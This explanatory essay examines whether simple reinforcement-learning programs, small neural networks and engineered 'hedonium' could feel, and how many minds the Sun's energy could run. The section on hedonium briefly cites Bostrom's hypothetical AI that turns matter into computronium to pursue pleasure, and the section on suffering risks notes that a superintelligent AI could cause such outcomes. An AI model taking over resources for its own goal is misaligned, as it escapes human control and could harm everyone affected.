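Systems smaller than the smallest insect brains, which have about 10,000 cells, may be able to feel. Some very simple computer programs also learn from reward and punishment, and a few writers think they might have a trace of welfare. If they do, the Landauer limit allows a vast number of them to run on very little power.

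### A program with 30 numbers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action. For example, a program might move along a row of ten squares. Entering square 10 gives a reward of 1, entering square 1 gives −1, and every other move gives 0. From either end, the next move leads back to square 5.

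The program stores 30 numbers. Ten of them, V(1) to V(10), estimate how much future reward to expect from each square. The other 20 are its preferences for stepping left or right from each square. It usually takes the step with the higher preference but sometimes picks one at random, so it keeps exploring.

After a step from square s to square s′ with reward r, the program calculates its reward prediction error:

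δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the program estimated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a driver who expects a 30-minute trip and finds, ten minutes in, that 35 minutes remain. The estimate was wrong by 15 minutes, and the driver can correct it without waiting to arrive. The program likewise corrects its estimate as it goes, by adding a tenth of δ to V(s), and it adds the same amount to its preference for the step it has just taken.

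Suppose V(7) is 0.40, V(8) is 0.60, and the program steps from square 7 to square 8. The error is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.14

V(7) therefore rises to 0.414, and the preference for stepping right from square 7 rises by 0.014. A step from square 2 into square 1 has the opposite effect. If V(2) is 0.10 and V(1) is 0.20, the error is −1 + 0.18 − 0.10 = −0.92, so V(2) falls to 0.008 and the program becomes less likely to make that move again.

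Each step takes about ten operations: one comparison, two multiplications, four additions or subtractions, and a few more to look up numbers and choose at random. If each operation erases about 100 bits, a step erases about 1,000 bits, which takes at least 2.9 × 10^-18 joules at room temperature. The 20 watts a human brain uses could power 7 × 10^18 steps per second at the Landauer limit, or about 2 × 10^12 on 2026 chips.

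In the middle estimate, emulating a human brain for one second erases 10^17 bits, the same number that 10^14 steps of this program erase. The program therefore produces more welfare per joule than a human emulation if each step contains more than 10^-14 of the welfare in one second of human experience.

### Whether the reward signal is pleasure

If a programmer adds 2 to every reward, the possible rewards become 1, 2 and 3 instead of −1, 0 and 1. Once every V has risen by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, the prediction errors and the program's behaviour are the same as before. On the simplest view, positive rewards are pleasant and negative ones painful, so the change would have removed all the program's pain without altering its behaviour.

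Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, looks for a better dividing line between pleasure and pain but leaves the question open. One candidate is whether the program would end its life if it could, but this gives no answer for a program with a fixed lifespan. Another is whether the program is seeking or avoiding something. That is unclear even for a program that balances a pole and receives −1 when the pole falls, since it could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

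Tying happiness to the prediction error, δ, avoids the problem with added constants. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness at each step as δ and leaves aside whether the agent is conscious of it. In the paper's example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her prospects are now much worse, so δ is negative and she is unhappy.

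The definition has some support from neuroscience, because bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely track reward prediction errors. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) argues that emotions are manifestations of temporal difference learning. Both emotions and prediction errors respond to a change in prospects, influence later actions and serve long-term well-being. This parallel shows that the two have similar functions, but not that a prediction error feels like anything.

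Evidence from people's reports is also weak. Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 players chose between safe rewards and gambles and rated their happiness. Their model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, against 0.59 for a model that added up the rewards. They call the result inconclusive because players expected rewards close to zero, which made the two models hard to tell apart.

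If the definition is right, most of the energy spent on a trained program produces no net happiness. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, since only luck can then surprise it, and good and bad luck cancel out. In another of their examples, an agent that receives the same reward over and over stays happy forever if it never updates its estimates, because every reward still exceeds what it expected. A program that cannot learn would therefore produce the most happiness per unit of energy.

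The size of δ is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles δ without changing what the program does, and Daswani and Leike accept that only the sign of happiness is meaningful when comparing agents. The forum post *Artificial suffering and Pascal's mugging* shows that if the size counted, the best thing an altruist could do would be to train programs with ever longer reward numbers, because each extra digit of memory allows a reward ten times larger. A usable measure would have to remove the scale, for example by dividing δ by the largest reward the program can receive.

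Tomasik doubts that prediction errors are what matters. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, its dopamine spikes at the cue, but people know that the main pleasure comes from eating. Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine and impairs this kind of learning, yet people who have it still enjoy things and suffer. Perhaps the reward r is closer to pleasure and the prediction error δ is only a teaching signal, but then the problem with added constants returns. Neither number seems to be pleasure on its own, so the rest of the system must matter too.

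### Tomasik's case for a very small moral weight

Tomasik thinks that present-day reinforcement learners have a very small but nonzero moral weight. He argues that sentience, the capacity for feeling, comes in degrees. If it were all or nothing, two completely unconscious animals would at some point have had a fully conscious child, even though the brains of parents and children differ very little. He also argues that learning from reward is one of the operations that give animals well-being, and that even simple programs perform a crude version of it.

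Tomasik compares judging whether something is sentient to seeing faces. People see a face most clearly when all the features are present, but they also see one in a piece of toast with two eyes and a mouth. On his view, there is no further fact about whether the toast is "really" a face or whether a simple program is "really" sentient. People who think consciousness is a definite fact will reject this, but Tomasik replies that they should still give simple programs some small probability of feeling, which serves the same purpose in his argument as a degree of sentience.

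The argument influenced some AI researchers. According to EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*, it inspired a group of that name, which Daswani, Leike and others founded.

Tomasik guesses that a fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more per learning update than such a program, though he admits that he made the number up. Suppose, just as arbitrarily, that 10,000 steps of the 30-number program matter as much as one second of a fly's life. Even with so little weight on each program, 290 kilowatts at the Landauer limit would run enough of them to matter as much as the world's roughly 10^19 insects, if all insects mattered as much as fruit flies. On 2026 chips, this would take about a terawatt.

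### Theories that require more than learning

Most scientific theories of consciousness require more than a reward signal. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to the rest of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that people can then talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. The 30-number program has no competing processes and nothing to combine.

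To show how little computation it would take to add a crude workspace, Tomasik imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. At each step it works out which of the three differs most from its usual level of reward, and sends that signal to the rest of its program. The robot uses the signal to change its behaviour, stores it in memory, and reports it when asked. This would take perhaps a few dozen extra operations, so the number of such robots that a joule could support would be only several times smaller.

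The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that a brain is aware because it contains a simplified model of its own attention. A crude version would add a few numbers to the program to record which sensor the robot is attending to. Other theories tie feeling to regulating a body, for example by keeping its temperature and energy within safe limits. A program could keep a number for its energy level and receive less reward as this number moved away from a target, which would also take little computation. If feeling requires a living body, the program feels nothing, and metabolism sets the limit on welfare.

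### The small-network argument

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) use this kind of construction as a general objection to theories of consciousness. They argue that for each leading theory, there is a tiny neural network that meets the theory's criteria but that hardly anyone would call conscious.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
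|---|---|
| Signals that loop back (recurrence) | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Three connected neurons |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, which two neurons can model |
| Competition between signals, with a stable winner | Seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and one that controls vigilance |
| Complex activity in a partly separate cluster | Nine neurons in three groups |

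Requiring many neurons does not solve the problem, because ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three in a line. Requiring intelligence doesn't solve it either, since a pocket calculator finds square roots better than most people. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the criteria may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient, and they propose the argument as a test for future theories.

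The other possible conclusion is that tiny networks are slightly conscious. Integrated information theory implies this, and Tomasik notes that under it even a single photodiode is minimally conscious. Herzog and colleagues object that this leaves the number of minds unclear. If two conscious networks of three neurons each are connected, the result could be one mind, two, or several new ones made of overlapping groups. A large brain might then contain as many minds as it has loops. No one could calculate minds per joule without a rule for counting them.

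*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applies a set of tests, including the small-network argument, to 13 theories. It also requires a theory to explain why people are sometimes conscious of the same stimulus and sometimes not, as when a briefly flashed arrow becomes invisible because another shape follows it. Explaining one such effect is not enough. Six model neurons can reproduce the way perception switches when each eye sees a different picture, but that doesn't make them a model of consciousness.

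Naccache (2020), who helped develop workspace theory, replied that the theory can answer the small-network argument. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defend a theory on which a conscious system must monitor its own perceptions, distinguishing activity it generates itself from activity caused by the outside world, and meaningful signals from noise. It must then pass the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. Two or three connected neurons cannot do this, and neither can the 30-number program.

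The reply works against the smallest networks, but it leaves the minimum size unknown, because nobody has worked out how much computing general reasoning takes. *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, a later comment by Herzog and Doerig on a related theory, argues that a system could perform functions such as reality monitoring without being conscious. A defender of such a theory can deny this. Like Aaronson's objection to conscious grids, the objection rests on a judgement about which systems are clearly unconscious, and no experiment can check that judgement from the outside.

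A theory could also be about a particular mechanism in brains instead of a function that any network might perform. An artificial network with the same function would then not be a counterexample, but the theory would not help us tell which programs feel.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. It backs away from harmful heat and from a touch on the head, and it learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. A hungry worm takes more risk than a well-fed one to reach food. The worm's aversions are more than fixed reflexes, because they depend on its past and its current needs.

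The worm's behaviour shows that 302 neurons are enough to learn avoidance, but not that the worm feels pain. The 30-number program also learns to avoid square 1, and adding an energy level would let it take more risks when its energy was low. Anyone who thinks the worm feels pain but the program does not must point to some other difference, such as the worm's living body or the chemicals it shares with people, including dopamine and serotonin.

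In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) gives roundworms a very low but nonzero chance of being sentient. He cites an informal estimate that the Earth contains 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and roundworms. Eight billion people together have about 7 × 10^20, less than 1 per cent of the total.

### How many minds a joule could support

The less computation a mind needs in order to feel, the more feeling minds a given amount of power can run. In the table, the computing needed for the bee and the worm is proportional to their number of neurons, as in the earlier comparison of bees and humans. The program takes ten steps per second, and each neuron in the two-neuron loop erases one bit ten times per second. The last column gives the expected welfare, as a fraction of a human's, at which a system would match a human emulation per joule. Expected welfare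 is the chance that the system feels anything multiplied by its welfare if it does.

| System | Bits erased per second | Number that 20 watts could run at the Landauer limit | Expected welfare needed to match a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain emulation | 10^17 | 70,000 | 1 |
| Honeybee emulation | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 billion | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| Roundworm emulation | 3.5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^-9 |
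| Program with 30 numbers | 10^4 | 7 × 10^17 | 10^-13 |
| Loop of two neurons | 20 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^-16 |

Sebo considers what such numbers imply for utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare. Derek Parfit pointed out that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would have more total welfare than a smaller population of very happy people. He called this the "repugnant conclusion". Sebo's version, the "rebugnant conclusion", is that utilitarians should prefer a vast number of slightly happy ants to a small number of very happy humans if the ants have more total welfare.

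He calls a second problem "Pascal's bugging". Even if microbes almost certainly feel nothing, a large enough number of them has more expected welfare than all humans. The name refers to Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger promises to repay the victim many times over. If the promised sum grows faster than the chance of getting it shrinks, a victim who maximizes expected value will eventually hand over the money.

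*Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, works through an example with imaginary insects bred for bliss. The insects have a 0.1 per cent chance of feeling anything, and each would have a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. The resources that sustain one person for a day would produce 100 million of them. Over a life of 100,000 days, their expected pleasure is

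0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes

The post gives the answer as 1,000, but the figures multiply to 10,000. Either answer strongly favours the insects, even though there is a 99.9 per cent chance that they feel nothing.

### What low weights and low probabilities can do

Sebo accepts the conclusion in theory but thinks that in practice humans may not need to prioritize creating insects soon, because people know little about how to make insects happy and the long-term future of all sentient beings may depend on human survival. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses several writers, including Sebo, who draw back from the most radical conclusions, perhaps without good reason. Sebo's practical reasons are weaker for digital minds, because engineers could choose what those minds experience.

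Giving tiny minds very low weight would avoid the conclusion. If welfare is proportional to computation, the 30-number program has 10^-13 of a human's welfare, which only ties it with a human emulation per unit of computation. Any doubt about whether it feels then puts the human ahead. Under the square-root rule, its welfare is about 3 × 10^-7 of a human's, and the program comes out ahead unless the chance that it feels is below about one in three million. If its feelings are as strong as a person's, that chance would have to be below one in ten trillion. Few people could justify being that confident about any question in the study of consciousness.

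Shiller avoids the problem in his estimate of future digital minds by counting only systems that already look like plausible candidates for moral concern. He scores each system from 1 to 3 on five traits, such as stable goals and general intelligence, and squares the total. The lowest possible result is 11 per cent of the highest, so tiny programs would dominate the estimate if he counted them. Counting only plausible candidates is reasonable for a forecast, but it leaves open whether the excluded systems feel.

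One could also ignore very small probabilities, as Sandberg and Manheim recommend. Sebo mentions this option too, though he would rather accept the strange conclusions than give up utilitarianism. Ignoring very small probabilities might exclude the two-neuron loop, but a one-in-a-thousand chance is too large to ignore, since people routinely insure against less likely events.

Another reply is that spending all the energy on one program is risky, because its copies either all feel or all feel nothing. Running more of them does not make it more likely that at least one feels. A civilisation that gave the program a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling and maximised expected welfare could spend all its energy on copies of it and have a 99.9 per cent chance of creating no welfare. Someone who dislikes that gamble can divide the energy among minds of several sizes, including some that almost certainly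 feel. This lowers expected welfare but makes it much more likely that some welfare is produced.

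## Matter arranged for the greatest pleasure or the worst suffering

Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, and engineers write learning programs to do useful work. A civilisation that wanted as much pleasure as possible from its energy could instead design matter for that purpose alone. Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* calls such matter "hedonium" and matter designed to produce the most pain "dolorium". Some writers say "utilitronium" instead of hedonium, though according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, "utilitronium" can also mean matter optimised for other kinds of value, such as satisfied preferences.

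Nobody knows what hedonium, matter arranged for the greatest pleasure, would look like. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. The AI turns matter into computronium, matter arranged for the most efficient computing, and uses it to run euphoric digital minds. To reduce the computation needed, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not need. The reduction could be large. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be as aware as anyone else.

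### Why pleasure and pain might cost the same

Shulman compared H, the units of pleasure that hedonium would produce per joule, with D, the units of pain that dolorium would produce per joule. He wrote that "by symmetry" he would expect the two to be equal unless someone gave him a reason to think otherwise.

Human experience seems to suggest that matter can produce more intense suffering than pleasure, since the worst pains feel stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this imbalance to evolution. A fatal injury prevents an animal from having any more offspring, while a single mating adds very few by comparison. Shulman and Bostrom add that the stakes per second differ too. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but starving takes weeks, so no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution therefore favored intense pain more than intense pleasure.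 An engineer would not be bound by this history and could design minds that find pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are awful.

The argument removes one reason to think that pain is more efficient, but it isn't evidence that the two are equal. Shulman also appealed to the choices people and animals make and to the number of neurons involved. Brian Tomasik's essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, published on Reducing Suffering, gives some support to the appeal to neurons. Many animals seem to have separate brain systems for reward and punishment. In crickets, for example, one chemical messenger carries reward signals and another carries punishment signals. Tomasik suggests this arrangement saves energy because both systems can stay quiet most of the time. If both systems fire faster to signal greater intensity, a strong pleasure and an equally strong pain should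 take roughly the same energy to signal. But the signal is only a small part of a mind's energy use, and the rest of the mind may do different things in pain than in pleasure.

Shulman also proposed distinguishing classical utilitarians, who give equal weight to pleasure and pain, from suffering-focused ones, who give more weight to pain, by asking how much hedonium they would want in exchange for allowing some dolorium. If H and D are equal, a classical utilitarian would accept one joule's worth of dolorium in return for slightly more than one joule's worth of hedonium. A suffering-focused utilitarian might demand 1,000 joules' worth of hedonium, or refuse any amount.

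### Knutsson's reply

Knutsson (2017) accepts that engineered beings could feel more pleasure and pain than people do, but objects that "H equals D" has no clear meaning until someone defines the units. To show the problem, he asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Calling a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon" would not help anyone work out how many of each a joule could produce.

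One standard proposal is that a unit of pleasure or pain is the smallest difference a subject can notice. Experimenters could perhaps measure this for mild pains in people. But the measure could be misleading for a machine designed to maximise the number of such differences. The machine might pass through an enormous number of barely distinguishable steps without ever suffering severely, and Knutsson thinks many people would see this as cheating.

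In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, much as places can be above or below sea level. If he is right, it makes sense to place both on one scale, which could answer part of this objection. Shulman's claim would still depend on a way to measure equal distances above and below zero.

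Another solution would be to define one unit of pain as the amount that one unit of pleasure just makes up for. H and D would then depend on moral views. A person who gives pain great weight would count more units of pain in the same dolorium, so whether H equals D would no longer be an engineering question.

Knutsson finds a related flaw in the test for telling utilitarians apart. Suppose two people both demand 1,000 joules' worth of hedonium to make up for one joule's worth of dolorium. One thinks pain matters 1,000 times as much as the same quantity of pleasure. The other gives both equal weight but thinks dolorium would produce 1,000 times as much pain per joule as hedonium would produce pleasure. The test can't distinguish them, but asking directly how much weight each gives to pain would.

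Even if H and D were equal, pain could be far more intense than pleasure, because hedonium is whatever produces the largest total pleasure per joule and might consist of a vast number of faint pleasures. Knutsson also suggests that dolorium might be easier to build than hedonium, though he does not say why. One possible reason is that evolution has produced extreme pain, so an engineer who could copy brains would have examples of agony but few of comparable bliss.

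On the other hand, Tomasik proposes in his essay that pleasure might be a state in which things are good enough to carry on as before, while pain is a state that calls for a change. If so, a mind in pain needs machinery for wanting and seeking a way out, and a contented mind may not. Dolorium would then need more computation per moment than hedonium. Tomasik admits that he remains very confused about the subject, so neither consideration settles which would be easier to build.

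### Whether any pleasure can make up for the worst suffering

Some philosophers reject the symmetry for a deeper reason. Magnus Vinding, in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, discusses the Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On this view, an undisturbed mind is already as well off as it can be, so hedonium could never be better than calm. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many unusually blissful states but denies that pleasure is anything positive. But people who feel perfectly fine still seek out music. An Epicurean can reply that they are relieving a faint craving, though it is hard to see what evidence would show that the craving was always there.

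Vinding also questions Shulman's remark that intense pleasures could make a life containing great pains "satisfying on balance". Some beings in torment say that nothing could compensate them. Adding up pleasures and pains overrules their judgement, whereas nobody objects to the absence of a pleasure that no one exists to want. A defender of adding them up can answer that a judgement made in agony may be no more reliable than one made in ecstasy.

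Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how a few plausible assumptions lead to an extreme conclusion.

1. Ten billion lives of unbroken agony are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. One such tortured life must then also be worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a million of them, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion million slightly bad ones, which contradicts step 1.
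3. However many excellent lives are added to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives alongside them makes the result worse than adding nobody.
4. By step 2, replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes the result worse still. No number of excellent lives can therefore make up for a single tortured one.

The argument also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the value of adding people does not depend on who else exists. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to count in favour of human extinction, because a long future will almost certainly contain at least one tortured life.

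One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject step 1 and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another is to reject step 3 and accept that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen finds that allowing some populations to be incomparable helps much less. Even then, if the future contained enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to end at once, however many blissful lives the future also contained.

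Views of this kind also have a problem near the threshold. Suppose a burn from water at one temperature is just bad enough that no happiness could make up for it, while a burn from water a hundredth of a degree cooler is not. On such a view, no benefit could justify accepting the extra hundredth of a degree. A defender can say that suffering might jump sharply even when temperature rises smoothly, but nobody has found such a jump. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* adds that giving extreme suffering absolute priority makes a view vulnerable to "philosophical mugging". On the simplest such view, for example, people should give up all ordinary happiness to make one case of extreme suffering slightly less likely.

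### Super-beneficiaries and the limits on them

Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. They need not be hedonium, since they could have friends and projects and do useful work. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might reach such high welfare, and physics limits some of them much more than others.

| Route | Example | What physics limits |
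|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copying an adult mind instead of raising a child | Number of minds running at once, through energy and memory |
| Cost of living | Living on far less energy than a human body needs | Brain-seconds per joule |
| Subjective speed | Living thousands of years in one calendar year | Speed, through signal delay and heat |
| Hedonic skew | Pleasures that never fade through boredom or tolerance | Nothing directly, but no moment can exceed the mind's best feeling |
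| Hedonic range | Bliss that no human brain can produce | No known limit |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wanting only that someone press a red button once | Almost nothing |
| Preference strength | Wanting something more strongly than any person could | No known limit, and no agreed unit of strength |
| Objective goods | Knowledge, achievement and friendship beyond the human range | Memory, for knowledge |
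| Mind scale | One mind with more computing power than all of humanity | Size of the mind, but not its welfare per joule |

Physics constrains the routes that add more minds or more moments of experience, because each extra moment takes computation, but we can infer little from it about the routes that raise the welfare in each moment. Hedonic range is the most important of these for a hedonist. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that engineered pleasures could match the worst human pains in intensity, and Shulman and Bostrom describe anything far beyond that as more speculative.

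Preference strength is hard to put an upper bound on because, like the size of a program's rewards, it has meaning only relative to the agent's other preferences. One could give every agent's preferences equal weight, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a complex mind.

Simple utilitarianism seems to require humans to hand over everything to such beings. Shulman and Bostrom instead recommend a compromise that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources. A total utilitarian would regard this as 99.99 per cent as good as giving these beings everything. Humans would also lose little, because 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^22 watts, about two billion times as much power as humanity now uses.

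### What one star could support

The Sun is the largest nearby source of energy and gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation might surround its star with enough structures to absorb all its light. Astronomers call this a Dyson sphere, and a realistic one would be a swarm of satellites. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how much computing a Dyson sphere could support.

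A Dyson sphere must radiate energy as fast as it absorbs it, or it would fairly soon become hot enough to fall apart. Its size therefore determines its temperature. A sphere at 300 kelvin would have a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The number of minds it could run can then be calculated in three steps.

1. The Landauer limit at 300 kelvin is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
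2. The Sun's output could therefore pay for 3.8 × 10^26 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.
3. Dividing by the number of bits erased per brain-second gives the number of human-like minds that could run in real time.

In the low case, a brain-second takes 10^19 erasures, and the Sun could support 1.3 × 10^28 minds. In the high case, a brain-second takes 10^15 erasures, and the Sun could support 1.3 × 10^32. The middle estimate of 10^17 erasures gives 1.3 × 10^30. Even the lowest of these numbers is more than a billion billion times the present human population.

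The middle step is the most secure. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives about 10^47 erasures per second at 290 kelvin, and *Dyson Spheres* (2020), an earlier paper by Wright, gives roughly the same number for a sphere as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Wright's more exact formula is

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_s)

Here L is the star's output, T is the sphere's temperature, and T_s is the star's surface temperature, about 5,800 kelvin for the Sun. The factor of 4/3 is there because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into surroundings at temperature T. The last factor accounts for the entropy that sunlight already has when it arrives. Together the two factors raise the result by about a quarter, which makes little difference here.

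A sphere at 30 kelvin could do ten times as much computation as one at 300 kelvin, but it would have to be 100 times wider, with 10,000 times the area. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would take about an Earth's mass of material. At the same thickness, the 30-kelvin sphere would need roughly 30,000 Earth masses, about 70 times the mass of all the planets.

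Some writers have proposed Matrioshka brains, nested shells that each run on the waste heat of the one inside. Wright finds that nesting brings little or no benefit. An inner shell can erase bits only by adding entropy to the light passing through it, which reduces how much entropy the outer shell can add. In the ideal case, the two shells together erase exactly as many bits as the outer one could alone.

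The next table starts from the middle estimate and changes one assumption at a time. It counts minds in human equivalents, so a bee that feels as strongly as a person counts as one.

| Assumption changed | Kind of assumption | Minds the Sun could support |
|---|---|---|
| None | Middle estimate | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Best conventional chips instead of the Landauer limit | Physics and engineering | 2 × 10^26 |
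| Sphere at 30 kelvin | Physics and engineering | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| Reversible computers that erase bits only to correct errors | Physics and engineering | 4 × 10^38 |
| Digital emulations feel nothing | Experience | 0 |
| Experience depends on the brain's finest physical detail | Experience | 4 × 10^15 |
| Only living brains feel, at 20 watts each | Experience | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Emulated bees feel as strongly as people | Experience | 1.2 × 10^35 |
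| Programs with 30 numbers feel as strongly as people | Experience | 1.3 × 10^43 |

The answer varies by 12 orders of magnitude depending on the assumptions about physics and engineering, mostly because of reversible computing. It varies by 27 orders of magnitude depending on the assumptions about experience, even excluding the case in which it is zero. The row for the finest physical detail uses the top of the range in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 95 gigawatts per emulation. Without the row that assumes a 30-number program could feel as strongly as a person, the spread from assumptions about experience is still 19 orders of magnitude. Better physics would therefore do little to narrow the estimate, because most of the uncertainty is about which systems feel and how strongly.

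The total matters to the dispute about extreme suffering. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, which in the middle case allows about 2 × 10^47 seconds of human-like experience. Some people may believe it would take more seconds of bliss than that to make up for one second of the worst pain. They would reject every plan for the solar system that included such a second, just as they would if they believed nothing could make up for it.

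### Suffering risks

A suffering risk is a risk of suffering on a far greater scale than any so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017) distinguish outcomes worse than human extinction from less severe ones that many people would still want to avoid. They also argue that a superintelligent AI could cause such outcomes or prevent them.

By the higher of the two estimates that Sebo cites, the Earth has about 10^24 neurons, the same number as 12 trillion people. If it has had that many for the past 500 million years, and if welfare is proportional to the number of neurons, the experience of all animals in that time amounts to about 2 × 10^29 human brain-seconds. Minds powered by the whole output of the Sun would have as much experience in 14 seconds in the low case, and in about a seventh of a second in the middle case.

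A civilisation could cause great suffering without intending to. It might simulate the evolution of animals to learn how often intelligence appears, and it could run the brains of every animal in that history thousands of times in an hour. If the simulated animals can feel, each run would repeat all their injuries and deaths. Deliberate cruelty, such as carrying out a threat to create dolorium (matter arranged for the worst suffering), could produce more suffering from the same energy.

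Vinding adds that competition could keep intense suffering around even when engineers can design it away. Extreme pain has motivated animals well, so designers competing to build highly motivated minds might use it again. Tomasik's essay uses an example from Len Schubert to show why pleasure alone is a poor substitute. A robot that enjoyed caring for its injuries would try to get injured, and one that enjoyed escaping injury would look for danger. Raising all the robot's feelings by the same amount would not help either because, as with the program whose rewards all rose by 2, its behaviour would not change.

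Tomasik thinks a working civilisation could probably reduce suffering greatly but not eliminate it, because some systems will always have to respond to signs that something is wrong, much as an animal in pain does. This problem does not affect hedonium, because it does not have to perform any tasks.

A limit on computation makes the worst outcome finite, so that outcome does not automatically outweigh everything else in expected value, though it can still be large enough to do so. In the middle case, a one-in-a-billion chance that the Sun's energy goes to minds in agony gives an expected 10^21 such minds, more than 100 billion times the number of people alive today.

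The ceiling is much less informative about how badly one mind could suffer. A mind whose parts must exchange signals within a tenth of a second, as in a moment of human consciousness, can be no more than 30,000 kilometres across, a little over twice the width of the Earth. A sphere of that size at 300 kelvin can radiate about 1.3 × 10^18 watts. At the Landauer limit, that much power would support about 5 × 10^21 times as much computation as a human brain performs.

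How much worse such a mind could feel than a person depends on how pain grows with computation. If the worst possible pain is one that takes up all of a mind's attention, the giant mind might suffer no more intensely than someone on fire. If pain grows with the square root of computation, its pain could be about 70 billion times as bad, and if pain grows in proportion to computation, 5 × 10^21 times as bad. The maximum firing rate of neurons limits how strong a pain signal can be in a living brain, but a digital mind has no such biological limit.

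Rationing energy would therefore limit how many minds could suffer at once far more reliably than it would limit how intensely each one suffered. Limiting intensity would require rules about how people design minds. Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise between humans and digital minds should include such rules, even if they somewhat disadvantage humans. Humanity can thrive without creating lives worse than any person has lived, and almost every moral view considers it very important to prevent such lives.
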